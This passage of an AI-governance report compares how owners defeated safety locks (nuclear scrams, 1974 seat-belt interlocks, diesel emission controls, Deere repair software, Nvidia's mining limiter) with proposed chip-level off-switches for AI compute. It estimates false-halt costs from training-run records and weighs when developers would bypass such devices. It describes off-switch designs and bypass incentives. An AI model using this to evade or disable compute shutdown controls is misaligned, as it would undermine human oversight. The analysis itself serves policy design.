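An operator who sees trouble coming can scram the reactor before the automatic system does. If that scram counts against the plant, the operator may wait and hope the problem goes away. The Nuclear Energy Institute raised this concern in March 2000, weeks before the NRC introduced its present system of indicators, and asked the NRC to leave manual scrams out of the count.

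The NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000) includes the commissioners' replies. Chairman Meserve noted that companies and other participants had discussed the matter at length without seeing a serious problem. Commissioner Merrifield had asked many plant managers about it over the previous year and heard no such concern. Commissioner Diaz was more sympathetic and wanted the NRC to look at why an operator had scrammed the reactor, not just count the event. They all agreed to include manual scrams at first and review the question soon.

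The NRC then tested an indicator that the industry proposed. It counted any unplanned shutdown completed within 15 minutes, by whatever method. In a six-month trial, the old and new indicators counted the same eight scrams. But when NRC staff reviewed the 92 scrams of 2000, they found 13 that the new indicator would probably have missed. They also concluded that the new indicator did nothing to remove the supposed disincentive, and kept the old indicator.

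The trial could not show whether the disincentive was real. A scram that an operator should have started but didn't would appear in neither count. The NRC also kept grading the trial plants by the old indicator, so their operators' incentives did not change.

The question matters because manual scrams provide much of the protection. In the Westinghouse study, they reduced the estimated chance of failure by about 75%, and at Salem they stopped the reactor twice. Operators still use them, since 315 of the 779 scrams on NukeWorker's list were manual, but that does not show that they act early enough. At Wolf Creek in Kansas in October 2010, operators first tried to reduce power to match a limited water supply. When the supervisor saw there was not enough time, he ordered a manual scram, but the automatic one came a second earlier. The operators may have had good reason to try reducing power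 first, and nothing suggests that they were thinking of the indicator.

By 2026 the industry was also using the count of unplanned scrams to argue against a separate indicator for scrams with complications. Riti proposes abolishing that indicator, partly because the main one already covers every unplanned scram, manual or automatic.

### How far the record applies to AI compute

The nuclear industry had decades to learn from the same machines. Many reactors run for 40 years or more, so a plant that traces a fault today can benefit for a long time. AI chips and their software change much faster, and some lessons about false halts would be out of date within a few years. Even with stable equipment, US reactors took about 15 years to go from eight scrams a year to between one and two. A new shutdown device for AI chips would probably also cause frequent halts at first.

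AI resembles nuclear power more closely in its small number of operators, since only a few companies train the largest models. However, nuclear companies share the causes of their scrams through INPO, partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers compete more directly and might not want rivals to know how their data centres fail. They also have no equivalent of the resident inspector, who can walk into the control room and ask why a channel is in bypass.

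The NRC had its own reason to want fewer scrams because, as Meserve wrote, each one is a sign of a challenge to the plant's safety systems. The regulator and the owner therefore both gained when a better feedwater valve prevented a scram. An AI regulator would lose little from a mistaken halt, so it might see no need to reduce such halts unless it expected developers to start bypassing the shutdown device.

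## Owners who defeated locks built into cars, tractors and graphics cards

A nuclear plant has resident inspectors who can ask why a protection channel is in bypass, but nobody inspects a private garage or farmyard. Governments and manufacturers have still built locks into machines that ordinary people own, and some owners have defeated them. Four cases are the seat-belt interlock on American cars of the 1974 model year, the emission controls on diesel pickup trucks, the repair software for Deere's farm machinery, and Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining.

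Owners objected to these locks for different reasons. A driver who disconnects a seat-belt interlock because his car will not start even with the belt fastened is reacting to a nuisance trip. If he disconnects it because he hates wearing a belt, the interlock was working as intended, and his action shows only that people resist being made to do things.

| Lock | What it did | Who bore the cost | False stops |
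|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats used their belts | The driver, at every start | Some |
| Diesel emission controls | Cut engine power after a fault | The truck's owner | Possible when a sensor fails |
| Deere's repair software | Reserved some electronic repairs for authorised dealers | The farmer, after a breakdown | Not the main complaint |
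| Nvidia's mining limiter | Slowed the card when it mined cryptocurrency | The miner, all the time | Not the main complaint |

### The seat-belt interlock

Before the 1972 models, only about a fifth of Americans used a lap belt when their car had one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, first required a warning light and buzzer, which owners easily bypassed. It then required an interlock on cars built after 15 August 1973, as a stopgap until air bags were ready. The starter would not work until each person in the front had sat down and then pulled out or buckled their belt.

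NHTSA had done little testing. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one earlier NHTSA-funded study, in which people drove rental cars. They wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock, about 50% with a buzzer and 23% with neither, but the difference between the interlock and the buzzer was not statistically significant. About a third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car. People are less likely to tamper with someone else's car, so the trial probably made the interlock look more acceptable than it was.

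The drivers' prediction was accurate. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) reported on a survey for NHTSA in 19 cities. Observers recorded belt use at the roadside, and interviewers later telephoned 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars. Of these drivers, 33% said that somebody had disabled their interlock, and another 13% said they fooled it at least some of the time.

Most of the defeats seem to have happened early in ownership. Among people who had owned their car for six months or less, 30% reported a defeated interlock, compared with 40% of those who had owned it for 15 to 18 months. These were different owners, so the comparison shows only roughly how soon the defeats happened. The share of people in the front seats of 1974 cars who wore both lap and shoulder belts fell from 64% in February 1974 to 41% in October.

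People who drove more were also more likely to have a defeated interlock. The share was 43% among those who drove at least 20,000 miles a year and 28% among those who drove less than 10,000. This fits the cost comparison earlier in the report, since a driver who starts his car more often gains more from disconnecting the interlock once. But the share also rose with income, from 23% of the poorest households to 40% of the richest, and the survey did not separate the effects of mileage and income.

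Drivers defeated about half of the interlocks themselves. Most of the other cases involved relatives, friends and mechanics, but 3% of all drivers named a dealer or salesman. The columnist Phyllis Schlafly, who had bypassed her own interlock, complained that the law prevented her dealer from doing it for her, but evidently some dealers did it anyway.

### How many defeats were reactions to false lockouts

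In the survey, 19% of drivers reported that the interlock had malfunctioned in some way, and about half of those were still driving with the fault uncorrected. For 9% of all drivers, the car would not start even with the belt fastened, which is a nuisance trip. Only 2% had a car that started without the belt fastened. Drivers may have noticed or mentioned this second fault less often because it is easier to live with.

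Even if every driver who was locked out by mistake then defeated the interlock, they would account for only 27% of the defeats. The real share could be well below that, because some of these drivers presumably had the fault repaired. But a driver might also have disconnected a working interlock after hearing about a neighbour's trouble, and the survey would not have shown the link.

Drivers who explained in their own words why they had defeated or circumvented the interlock most often mentioned inconvenience, discomfort and short trips, each cited by 11 or 12% of all drivers. False lockouts were not a separate category, though some may have been counted as inconvenience.

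Differences between makes of car also suggest that the belt itself mattered more than faulty electronics. Only 6% of Chrysler owners said their car had failed to start with the belt fastened, compared with 16% of American Motors owners and 14% of owners of foreign cars. Yet people in Chryslers were the least likely to wear both belts, at 38%, compared with 54% in American Motors cars and 62% in foreign ones. Chrysler owners complained unusually often that the belts locked or came up short when they pulled them out. Five groups of cars are too few to confirm this, especially since buyers of small foreign cars may already have been keener on belts.

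Some drivers objected to stops that were correct but served no purpose. Six per cent of all drivers mentioned wanting to start the engine for a special purpose, such as warming it up, working on it or moving the car in the driveway. They had a legitimate task that the designer had not provided for, as did the German lathe operators who needed a faster spindle speed than the set-up mode allowed.

A device can also obstruct people who intend to obey it. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports on a later trial of a gearshift interlock, in which 16 participants said they always wore a belt. The interlock blocked all 16 at first because they tried to put the car in gear before buckling up. It was working as designed, so a record of faults would not have included these stops.

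The 1974 interlock had a large effect even though many owners defeated it. In October 1974, 41% of people in 1974 cars were wearing both belts, compared with 5% in 1973 cars, which had only the light and buzzer. Some of the gain may have come from the new one-piece belts. A separate study that the Transportation Research Board describes found that 59% of drivers of 1974 cars wore at least a lap belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars. A safety device can evidently still do a lot of good when a third of owners have disabled it, provided that each of them puts mainly himself at risk. The same rate would be much worse for a shutdown mechanism that had to work on every machine.

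### Repeal as a form of defeat

Drivers also wrote to Congress. According to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*, the volume and vehemence of their letters impressed members of the House, who voted 339 to 49 for an amendment to end the interlock requirement. Congress repealed the requirement in the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, which became law on 27 October, after the interlock rule had been in force for 14 months.

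The law did more than remove the requirement. A White House memorandum, *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974), summarised it as prohibiting interlock and continuous buzzer systems. In his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974), President Ford called the interlock's aim laudable but the system "intensely unpopular" and an unacceptable intrusion by the government into people's lives. He urged Americans to keep wearing their belts. He objected to compulsion, and did not mention cars that the interlock had wrongly kept from starting.

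The repeal removed the interlock's protection from all later models, even for buyers who were content with the device, whereas a driver who disconnects an interlock removes it from only one car. In the survey, 39% of drivers had an intact interlock and did not want to defeat it. Another 23% would have liked to defeat theirs but had not done so, often because they had never got round to it. Only 2% of all drivers said they left it alone because of the law.

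Congress also left little in place of the interlock. From early 1975, new cars needed only a warning light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. When NHTSA later tested this reminder with rental drivers in Phoenix, 13.1% of those who had it wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder. According to Automotive Fleet, NHTSA also found that belt use was progressively lower in the 1975 to 1977 models.

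The interlock was easier to repeal because it arrived before most people were convinced that belts were useful. Westefeld and Phillips cite an estimate that belts could have prevented 10,000 to 15,000 of the 57,000 road deaths in 1972, but a motorist heard the buzzer every morning and might never have a serious crash. Americans later accepted state laws that required belts and were enforced with fines. By the early 2000s, about 75% of people wore them.

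The failed interlock made NHTSA and the car makers wary of intrusive devices, and the Transportation Research Board found that both were still wary nearly 30 years later. In the gearshift trial, about 80% of participants accepted a gearshift interlock, but only 32% favoured one on the ignition. A shutdown device that performs badly in its first year may therefore make it harder to introduce a better one later.

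Motorists had to write a great many letters to change the law on interlocks. The few firms that train large AI models could lobby much more easily, and would probably argue, as Ford did, that they supported the rule's aim.

### Diesel pickups

A diesel engine's emission controls can cut its power when they develop a fault. The loss of power gives the owner a reason to repair equipment whose failure would mostly harm other people, but a faulty sensor can also slow a truck that has nothing else wrong with it. Of the four cases, this is the closest to an industrial nuisance trip, and to the example of the factory whose neighbours bear most of the damage.

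*Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), by enforcement staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), estimates the extent of tampering using evidence from about five years of investigations. It counts only pickups weighing 8,500 to 14,000 pounds when loaded, and only tampering after 2009 and before 2020, according to DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020). CleanTechnica's *Diesel Cheating May Involve Millions Of Pickup Trucks* (2020) gives the total as 557,478 trucks, or about 55,000 a year.

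That was about 15% of the trucks of this kind originally certified with emission controls, according to a podcast by EPA (2023). The podcast also gives one staff member's estimate of up to 40% of all diesel trucks, which would include other types of truck, partly tampered ones and those of customers whose suppliers investigators had not yet identified. As one person's estimate, the 40% deserves less weight than the 15%, but the 15% is probably too low because it is based on the suppliers that investigators had found.

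Green Car Reports puts the extra pollution at more than 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides over the trucks' lifetimes, equivalent to adding more than nine million compliant pickups to the roads. Each tampered truck therefore adds about as much pollution as 16 compliant ones. Unlike with seat belts, a minority of owners can undo much of the benefit of emission controls.

These figures do not show how many owners were reacting to a false power cut. The total may include owners whose sensor kept failing, owners who had a real fault but did not want to pay for the repair, and owners who wanted a more powerful truck. The diesel case shows that many owners will defeat a lock when other people bear most of the harm, but it is weaker evidence about nuisance trips.

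Manufacturers can defeat emission controls too. According to EPA's account of the settlement, the engine maker Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion in penalties and related claims over software in nearly a million Ram pickups sold from 2013 to 2023. Owners had not installed the software, and many may not have known about it, so an agency that watched only owners would miss it.

The EPA pursued tampering through civil enforcement, but in 2025 and 2026 it also relaxed the power cuts. If the change mainly prevents power cuts caused by bad sensors, it resembles a nuclear plant's approved change to a trip setting and gives honest owners less reason to tamper. But it could also let people drive longer with a real fault, which would make the air dirtier even though fewer owners break the law. Tampering could fall in either case, so a fall would not show which had happened.

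### Deere's repair software

Many repairs to a modern tractor or combine harvester require software. A mechanic may have to clear a fault code, for example, or "pair" a new electronic part with the machine before it will work. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Deere, and five states eventually joined the lawsuit. The FTC alleged that Deere made the only tools that could perform all electronic repairs and gave the full version only to its authorised dealers. Deere called the lawsuit baseless, according to CBS News' *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*. It argued that it could not monopolise repair services because it did not provide them directly.

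So the software was mostly working as Deere intended. According to DRG News (2025), the FTC complained that the restrictions raised farmers' costs, denied them the use of their own labour, and kept them from planting and harvesting on a reliable schedule. Some farmers turned to unofficial software. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Drive that farmers had resorted to hacking their own equipment to get it running again. Nobody seems to have published how many did so.

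False stops and repair locks can make each other worse. Emission controls can put a farm machine into "limp mode", and a farmer without the dealer's software may be unable to restart it normally. Suppose a faulty sensor does this three times in a harvest. A farmer who can clear the fault himself in 20 minutes loses an hour in total, but one who has to wait a day for a technician each time loses three days, and rain may ruin part of his crop. The same faulty sensor gives the second farmer far more reason to look for unofficial software.

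For AI compute, who can reset a false halt may matter as much as how often halts occur. An engineer on site might tolerate several short halts a year if he could clear them himself, but might not if each one required a new chip licence from an office that closed at weekends.

Deere's early voluntary agreements with farm groups did not end the dispute. 404 Media reports that the promised tools were often unavailable, expensive or inferior to the dealers' tools, and that the agreements were hard to enforce. While the FTC's case was under way, Deere launched a repair tool for owners at $195 a year, according to USAgNet's *John Deere Gets Access to Competitor Data in FTC Case*. A year later, the tool had about a thousand daily users. This small number is a poor measure of demand, because people open repair software only when something breaks, many owners had not heard of the tool, and some functions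 were still missing.

Deere agreed to settle on 8 July 2026. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), the FTC's chairman says the agency secured farmers and independent repairers ten years of access to the same resources as dealers, on fair and reasonable terms. Deere must release the remaining functions by the end of 2026. New tools become available to everyone once more than half of its dealer locations have them. The order specifically covers restarting a machine after an emissions-related shutdown, according to the FTC. Deere must also pay the five states $1 million (Insurance Journal, *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions*, 2026).

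The order has the force of law only once a judge signs it. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission, Plaintiff v. Deere & Company, Defendant* mentions the settlement but lists the case as pending. Deere has also agreed to settle a separate class action by farmers for $99 million. The court will hold its final hearing on that deal on 19 January 2027, according to Victoria (2026) in *John Deere's $99 Million Repair Settlement Covers Owners Who Paid Deere Dealers*.

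Here the government sided with owners against a private lock, and it could do so without giving up a safety rule. The line between a private lock and a safety rule is not always clear, though, because software that repairs an emission control may also help someone disable it. When Maryland lawmakers considered a right-to-repair bill in 2023, Schaeffer (2023) attached the EPA's tampering report to his testimony, *Regarding House Bill HB0712*. He spoke for a group representing diesel engine makers, which have a commercial interest in repairs as well as a legal duty to control emissions.

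### Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021, the chip maker Nvidia introduced a limiter that slowed graphics cards when they were used to mine cryptocurrency. Nvidia then accidentally released driver software that removed the limit. Other people found partial ways around the limiter and, by 2022, a complete one.

The miners wanted to mine faster and were not reacting to false alarms, since the limiter correctly detected mining. To use invented figures, suppose a miner owns 1,000 cards that each earn $2 a day with the limiter and $4 without it. Removing the limit would earn him another $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year. The seat-belt interlock caused drivers only a few seconds' delay and some discomfort, yet a third of them had one that had been defeated.

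Someone had to disable each seat-belt interlock separately, but a software method of unlocking a graphics card can spread to every owner of the same model. The manufacturer's own mistake can spread just as quickly. A company with thousands of identical AI chips would be in a similar position to the miner, since it could divide the cost of finding one method among all of them.

The comparison with large data centres is limited because a miner could use unlocked cards at home, where nobody was likely to look for them, while a large data centre has a known address, many employees and contracts to protect. Its operator would also need a bypass that kept working after regular software updates and, if a regulator required the lock, got through inspections.

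### Locks that owners left alone

These four cases are known because something went wrong, as are the accidents that investigators write about. A lock that works without trouble for ten years gives nobody a reason to sue or write a news story.

Some of the evidence in each case, though, covers owners who left the lock alone. More than half of the drivers in the interlock survey had neither defeated nor circumvented it, even though most disliked it. By the EPA's estimate, about 85% of the diesel pickups still had at least some of their controls, and even by the much higher guess, 60% of diesel trucks were untouched.

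Deere's lock may have held best. Lawyers for the farmers estimate that well over 200,000 of them paid Deere or its dealers for repairs to large equipment between January 2018 and May 2026. Some would have gone to a dealer anyway, but the class action rests on the claim that many had no real choice. According to a court document that Tsai quotes, the $99 million would return between 26% and 53% of what the farmers were overcharged. That implies total overcharges of about $190 million to $380 million, or less than $1,900 per farmer over eight years. Many farmers may have considered that too little to justify risking an expensive machine on unofficial software. However, the estimate covers only labour, and a combine standing idle during harvest could cost much more.

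Owners may leave a breakable lock in place because defeating it is tedious, because they fear damaging the machine, or because they never get round to it. These obstacles are weak for a large company, which can assign engineers to the task. A company with 50,000 chips also has more reason to defeat the lock, because a delay that would hardly bother the owner of one chip would lose the company 50,000 times as much computing time.

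## Operating records of AI training runs and the cost of a halt

Large AI training runs often halt, sometimes several times a day, because chips break, networks fail or software crashes. Few of these halts involve safety shutdowns, but restarting takes much the same work whatever the cause. Records of past runs can help estimate the number of halts and the cost of each, which are both used in the earlier model of the bypass decision. They also show how engineers treat automatic checks that stop a run by mistake.

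### Why one failed chip stops the run

Developers train a large model on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation. In each training step, every GPU processes its share of the data or its part of the model. The GPUs then exchange results, and the software adjusts the model. No GPU can begin the next step until the exchange is complete, so when one fails, the others wait. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *FFTrainer* that this exchange does not tolerate failures, so the whole job has to restart.

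Zhao and colleagues put the average time between failures of a single GPU at about 80,000 hours, or nine years. At that rate, one GPU in a group of 16,000 would fail every five hours on average. The network, power supply and software also fail.

A training run regularly saves a checkpoint so that it doesn't have to start over after a halt. The checkpoint contains the model, the extra data the training method needs to continue, and a record of how far the run has got through its training material. A checkpoint from the main training stage of Beam, a language model with about 500 billion parameters, took up 7.7 terabytes, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

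After a failure, the system shuts the job down, swaps the faulty machine for a spare, reconnects the GPUs and loads the last checkpoint. The run then repeats every step it had completed since that checkpoint. Reflection AI used 16 of the 18 machines in each rack for training and ran less important work on the other two until it needed them as spares.

Some faults can be fixed without rescheduling every machine in the job. *MoFa* (2025) distinguishes that step from restarting a crashed process or replacing a faulty machine. In *PHOENIX* (2026), Xie, Chen and colleagues replaced failed machines in about 40 seconds without ending the job, but they tested this on at most 512 GPUs and caused the failures themselves.

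### The loss from each halt

Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every T hours, and a restart takes R hours. If a halt comes at a random moment, the run loses half the interval's work on average, so the average loss per halt is:

R + T/2

With a half-hour restart and checkpoints two hours apart, each halt costs 1.5 hours.

More frequent checkpoints leave less work to repeat, but saving them can slow or pause the training. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LayerCheck*, cite earlier work in which checkpointing took up to 12% of training time, and 43% in extreme cases. Let δ be the time each save costs and M the average time between halts. The share of time lost to saving, repeated work and restarts is then roughly:

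δ/T + T/(2M) + R/M

The restart term does not depend on T, so the best interval is the one that minimises the sum of the other two. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GoCkpt*, find it by setting the derivative, −δ/T² + 1/(2M), to zero, which gives:

T = √(2δM)

Under the Young–Daly rule, the best interval between checkpoints is proportional to the square root of the average time between halts, so four times as many halts only halve it. At that interval, saving checkpoints takes as much time as repeating lost work.

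Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies the rule to a cluster of 504 GPUs that trained the language model Solar Open in 2025. In the main stage of training, each save took about 18 seconds, and the run stopped abnormally once every 56.2 hours on average. The rule gives an interval of 45 minutes between saves, but the operators saved every 2.2 hours. Saving and repeated work therefore took up 2.2% of their time, when 1.3% was possible. They came much closer to the best interval in the last stage, but for most of the run they put up with an avoidable loss of almost 1% of their time. This suggests that operators might not react much to a false halt that wasted a fifth as much.

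Lablup notes that operators who ended a training run themselves often did so shortly after a checkpoint and lost only three to six minutes of work, whereas some unexpected failures lost two to three hours. If a shutdown order came with a few minutes' notice, operators could save first and would lose little more than the time needed to restart. Such notice would not suit an emergency in which every minute mattered.

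The rule also assumes that halts are much rarer than checkpoints. Xie and colleagues quote figures for clusters of around 100,000 GPUs, with a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute stall after each one and a checkpoint about every 33 minutes. On these figures, each failure loses nearly 27 minutes, longer than the average time between failures. If failures are random, the run would fail before its next checkpoint about five times out of six. A developer with that many GPUs has to save much more often or recover without stopping the whole job.

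### Records from large runs

Beam's main training stage used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days. Its goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on work that Reflection AI kept, was 77.0%. The company counted as lost 1.7 days when it used the cluster for other purposes. If those days were excluded, goodput would be about 83%.

The run recovered from failures 103 times, or about once every five hours. It typically completed its first new step 9.7 minutes after a failure, but then ran slowly. The median time to regain 90% of normal speed was 34 minutes, and the median to regain 95% was 50 minutes. In 19 cases it crashed again before it was back to speed. Reflection AI estimates that each restart took roughly an hour in total, although the GPUs were doing some useful work for most of that hour.

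Goodput does not count slow running as a loss. The average speed over all steps was about six-sevenths of the normal speed. With this slowdown also counted, the run did about two-thirds of the work the same GPUs could have done in 21.9 days at full speed without a break.

Lablup identified 23 abnormal stops in 1,294 hours of training for Solar Open. On average, each lost 0.98 hours of progress. Loading the checkpoint and data took another 33 minutes, which brings the total loss to about 1.5 hours if the first restart works. The first restart often failed, and only 13 of the 104 sessions that operators started by hand reached the point of training. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when an automatic retry restored the run and 3.3 hours when people restored it, though four automatic recoveries are too few for a firm comparison. The slowest manual recovery took 53 hours. Lablup attributes such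 delays to failures at night or at weekends.

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a better result in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, which covers the Chinese company that owns TikTok. A three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. Across the company's platform, 17.3% of recorded incidents over three months were manual restarts, in which engineers interrupted training to change the code or the data. Engineers evidently accept a halt readily when they expect to gain from it.

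*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports an older and much-quoted record, that of Meta's Llama 3 (2024), whose training run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Hardware failures caused 78% of them, and Meta still kept effective training time above 90%. Zhang and colleagues describe the training of a still earlier model, OPT-175B, which needed more than 105 restarts in 33 days on 992 GPUs and never ran for more than 2.8 days without stopping.

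The runs differ greatly in size, so they are easier to compare by the GPU-hours each completed per interruption, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour.

| Run | GPUs in training | Hours between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 | 29,000 |
| Solar Open | 480 | 56.2 | 27,000 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 | 51,000 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | 7.5 | 7,500 |

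Beam and Solar Open were interrupted at almost the same rate per GPU, although one run was 13 times the size of the other. At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would halt about every 17 minutes, close to the figure Xie and colleagues quote. At Llama 3's rate, it would halt every half hour, which matches another estimate Lablup cites. The developers did not all count interruptions in the same way, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

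The percentages of productive time are harder to compare. Reflection AI counted other uses of its cluster as lost time, and ByteDance was presenting a system it had built to keep that percentage high. Companies are also more likely to publish records of runs that ended in a finished model than of runs they abandoned.

### Short halts and long waits

Suppose a shutdown device mistakenly halts all of a developer's 100,000 GPUs once a month. At 1.5 hours per halt, as for Solar Open, the developer loses 150,000 GPU-hours, or about 0.2% of the month. That costs $450,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. The cluster would already have well over a thousand ordinary halts a month, so its engineers might hardly notice one more.

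If the developer needs an outside body's permission to restart, and getting it takes two days, the wait alone takes up 6.6% of the month. It wastes 4.8 million GPU-hours, worth $14.4 million at the same price. The device would have to cause 32 of the shorter halts in a month to waste as much, whatever a GPU-hour costs.

The next table adds the 1.5-hour restart to each wait and gives the loss over a year.

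| False halts per year | Wait for permission | Hours lost per year | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | None | 18 | $5.4 million |
| 12 | 4 hours | 66 | $19.8 million |
| 6 | 2 days | 297 | $89.1 million |
| 12 | 2 days | 594 | $178.2 million |

If the developer has 12 false halts a year and a two-day wait after each, halving the number of halts would save 297 hours a year, while cutting the wait to four hours would save 528. A regulator worried about bypassing might therefore achieve more by taking calls at weekends than by making its device more accurate. A bypass that saved $5.4 million a year might not be worth the legal risk to a large company, but one that saved $178 million could pay for many engineers and lawyers.

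The example assumes that all the GPUs stand idle during the wait. If the order covered only one training run, the developer could use the GPUs for something else, as Reflection AI did for 1.7 days. The example also leaves out the cost of releasing the model late, which could be larger than the cost of the computing time if a competitor released a model first.

### Serving customers

A halted training run can resume from its checkpoint and finish late. Lost time is harder to make up for a company that sells the use of a trained model, because customers who get no reply may go elsewhere.

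Ordinary faults do less damage to a service, though, because each copy of the model runs on its own group of GPUs. When one group fails, the others can keep answering. Beam's later training shows the difference. In one stage, the model practised tasks, and about 80% of the machines did nothing but generate its attempts. When one of these machines failed, the system repaired the affected group while training went on. A fault that took down several racks lost only about 7% of the work in one batch. A shutdown device that stopped every chip at once would remove this protection.

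A developer that earns $47 billion a year from its services, roughly the annual run rate that Anthropic stated in May 2026, earns about $5.4 million an hour. If all service stopped, a halt of 1.5 hours would put $8 million of revenue at risk, and a two-day wait $258 million.

These figures are upper limits on the revenue lost during the halt, because subscribers who have already paid may not get a refund and some customers will send their requests later. The figures don't include the loss from customers who leave for good, which could matter more after two days than after an hour and a half.

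The 100,000 GPUs in the training example cost $300,000 an hour, about one-eighteenth as much. On these assumptions, a developer would have a much stronger motive to disable a shutdown device on the machines that serve customers than on those that train its next model.

### Detectors that stop runs by mistake

Training clusters also have nuisance trips. A GPU that stops responding may have failed or may just be slow, and if it is only slow, ending the job causes a needless restart. Zhao and colleagues give ten minutes as the default waiting time in NCCL, Nvidia's software for communication between GPUs, and say the wait is meant to avoid unnecessary restarts. Wan and colleagues give 30 or 60 minutes. But if the GPU has failed, keeping 16,000 GPUs waiting for ten minutes wastes about 2,700 GPU-hours.

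Operators can also avoid false halts by having a detector take a milder action than stopping the job. On Beam's cluster, a machine that failed a routine health check could not take new jobs until somebody repaired it, but the check did not interrupt the job already running. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that looks for machines slowing a run down. It monitors the machines without disturbing the run and tests them outside the run before they return to service.

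ByteDance sometimes deliberately accepts false positives. If engineers cannot quickly tell which machine is at fault, the system removes the whole suspected group, including healthy machines, because thousands of GPUs would otherwise sit idle during the search. ByteDance keeps spare machines ready, so it loses little by doing this.

Before the last fifth of Beam's main training stage, Reflection AI restarted the run with several fixes, and goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. The fixes included new alert thresholds, a different checkpoint interval and better detection of hardware faults. The company made these changes together, so the thresholds' share of the gain is unknown.

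Operators also work around problems informally. On the Solar Open cluster, they gave small jobs to machines they suspected of slowing the training run, to keep those machines out of it. Three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions. The cluster had only three spares, so an automatic restart could be short of machines when these small jobs occupied the spares.

Engineers have switched off automatic functions that disturb a training run. Reflection AI disabled the automatic clearing of unused memory, which happened at different times on different machines and held up the rest. It cleared memory on all of them every 50 steps instead. Amazon's engineers got faster and steadier training by holding the speed of the CPUs constant, which normally varies automatically. Neither function was a safety check. The companies describe retuning their fault detectors or softening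 their response, but not turning them off. This is only weak evidence that nobody turns them off, because a company describing its own engineering has little reason to mention a disabled check.

Even a complete record would be weak evidence of how operators would treat shutdowns that protect other people. A training fault mainly harms the operator, who may lose computing time to a hung run or end up with a damaged model, so operators want their detectors to work. During Beam's training, a software bug kept some network failures from ending the job, which hung until a timer stopped it. Reflection AI treated the missing stop as a defect and worked around it. Operators can also read the error logs, change a threshold the same afternoon and restart without asking anyone. They might be able to do none of these things after a halt imposed from outside, so their patience with a crash every five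 hours is a poor guide to how they would react to such a halt.

One delay in the Solar Open records did come from a missing permission. After staff replaced some hardware, nobody renewed the GPU licences, and restarts failed for hours because too few machines could join the run. The licences had no safety purpose. The operators fixed this by switching to a floating licence, which machines can share.

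## Proposed shutdown hardware for AI chips and how it could trip falsely

Several safety proposals would make an AI chip stop or slow down when its licence runs out. This would expose chips to a failure like the one on the Solar Open cluster, where a lapsed software licence kept machines from rejoining a training run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design. No such chips are in large-scale use, so the likely causes and frequency of false halts have to be estimated from the designs and by calculation.

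### Petrie's embedded off-switch

Petrie would place thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing, and keeps a usage allowance, which is the number of operations it will still permit. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. Once raised, it falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero again, the block halts the logic it controls, and the chip can no longer calculate correctly.

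To raise its allowance, a block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser could be a national regulator or a group of countries. It signs the number with a secret key and returns the result as a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer permanently wired into the circuit, and adds to the allowance if the signature is valid.

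One block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Petrie wants this many because anyone trying to use a stolen chip would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Any single block can disrupt the chip by mistake, so for false halts the arrangement amounts to one-out-of-10,000 voting.

He chose a dead-man switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. That reason applies to stolen and smuggled chips, but a large AI developer's data centre has a known address and a network connection, so an "off" command could also work there.

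### Other designs and their readiness

Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes two alternatives. Under offline licensing, which the research institute RAND has examined, a chip with an expired licence keeps running at 1% of its normal performance. This is less disruptive than a stop if the chip works alone. But chips in a training run wait for one another, so one expired chip could make an hour's work take about four days. A reactor that partially reduces its power still produces useful electricity.

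The other alternative is a guarantee processor, a separate unit in a sealed enclosure that monitors every instruction and data transfer to and from the AI chip. This design has only one enclosure to protect, but the processor is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. If its sensors detect tampering, it erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses, so a false alarm could destroy a healthy chip.

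Cutting the electricity needs no new chips, but with Petrie's design it would reset every allowance to zero. After even a brief power failure, the chips would need new licences before they could work again.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale of readiness. Guarantee processors and off-switches, including offline licensing, are on the third step, "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Licensing that builds on security features already in commercial chips is "near-term", but would be less resistant to physical attack. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account, and often do. For chip mechanisms in general, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment, or about five and a half to eight years.

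### Causes of a false halt

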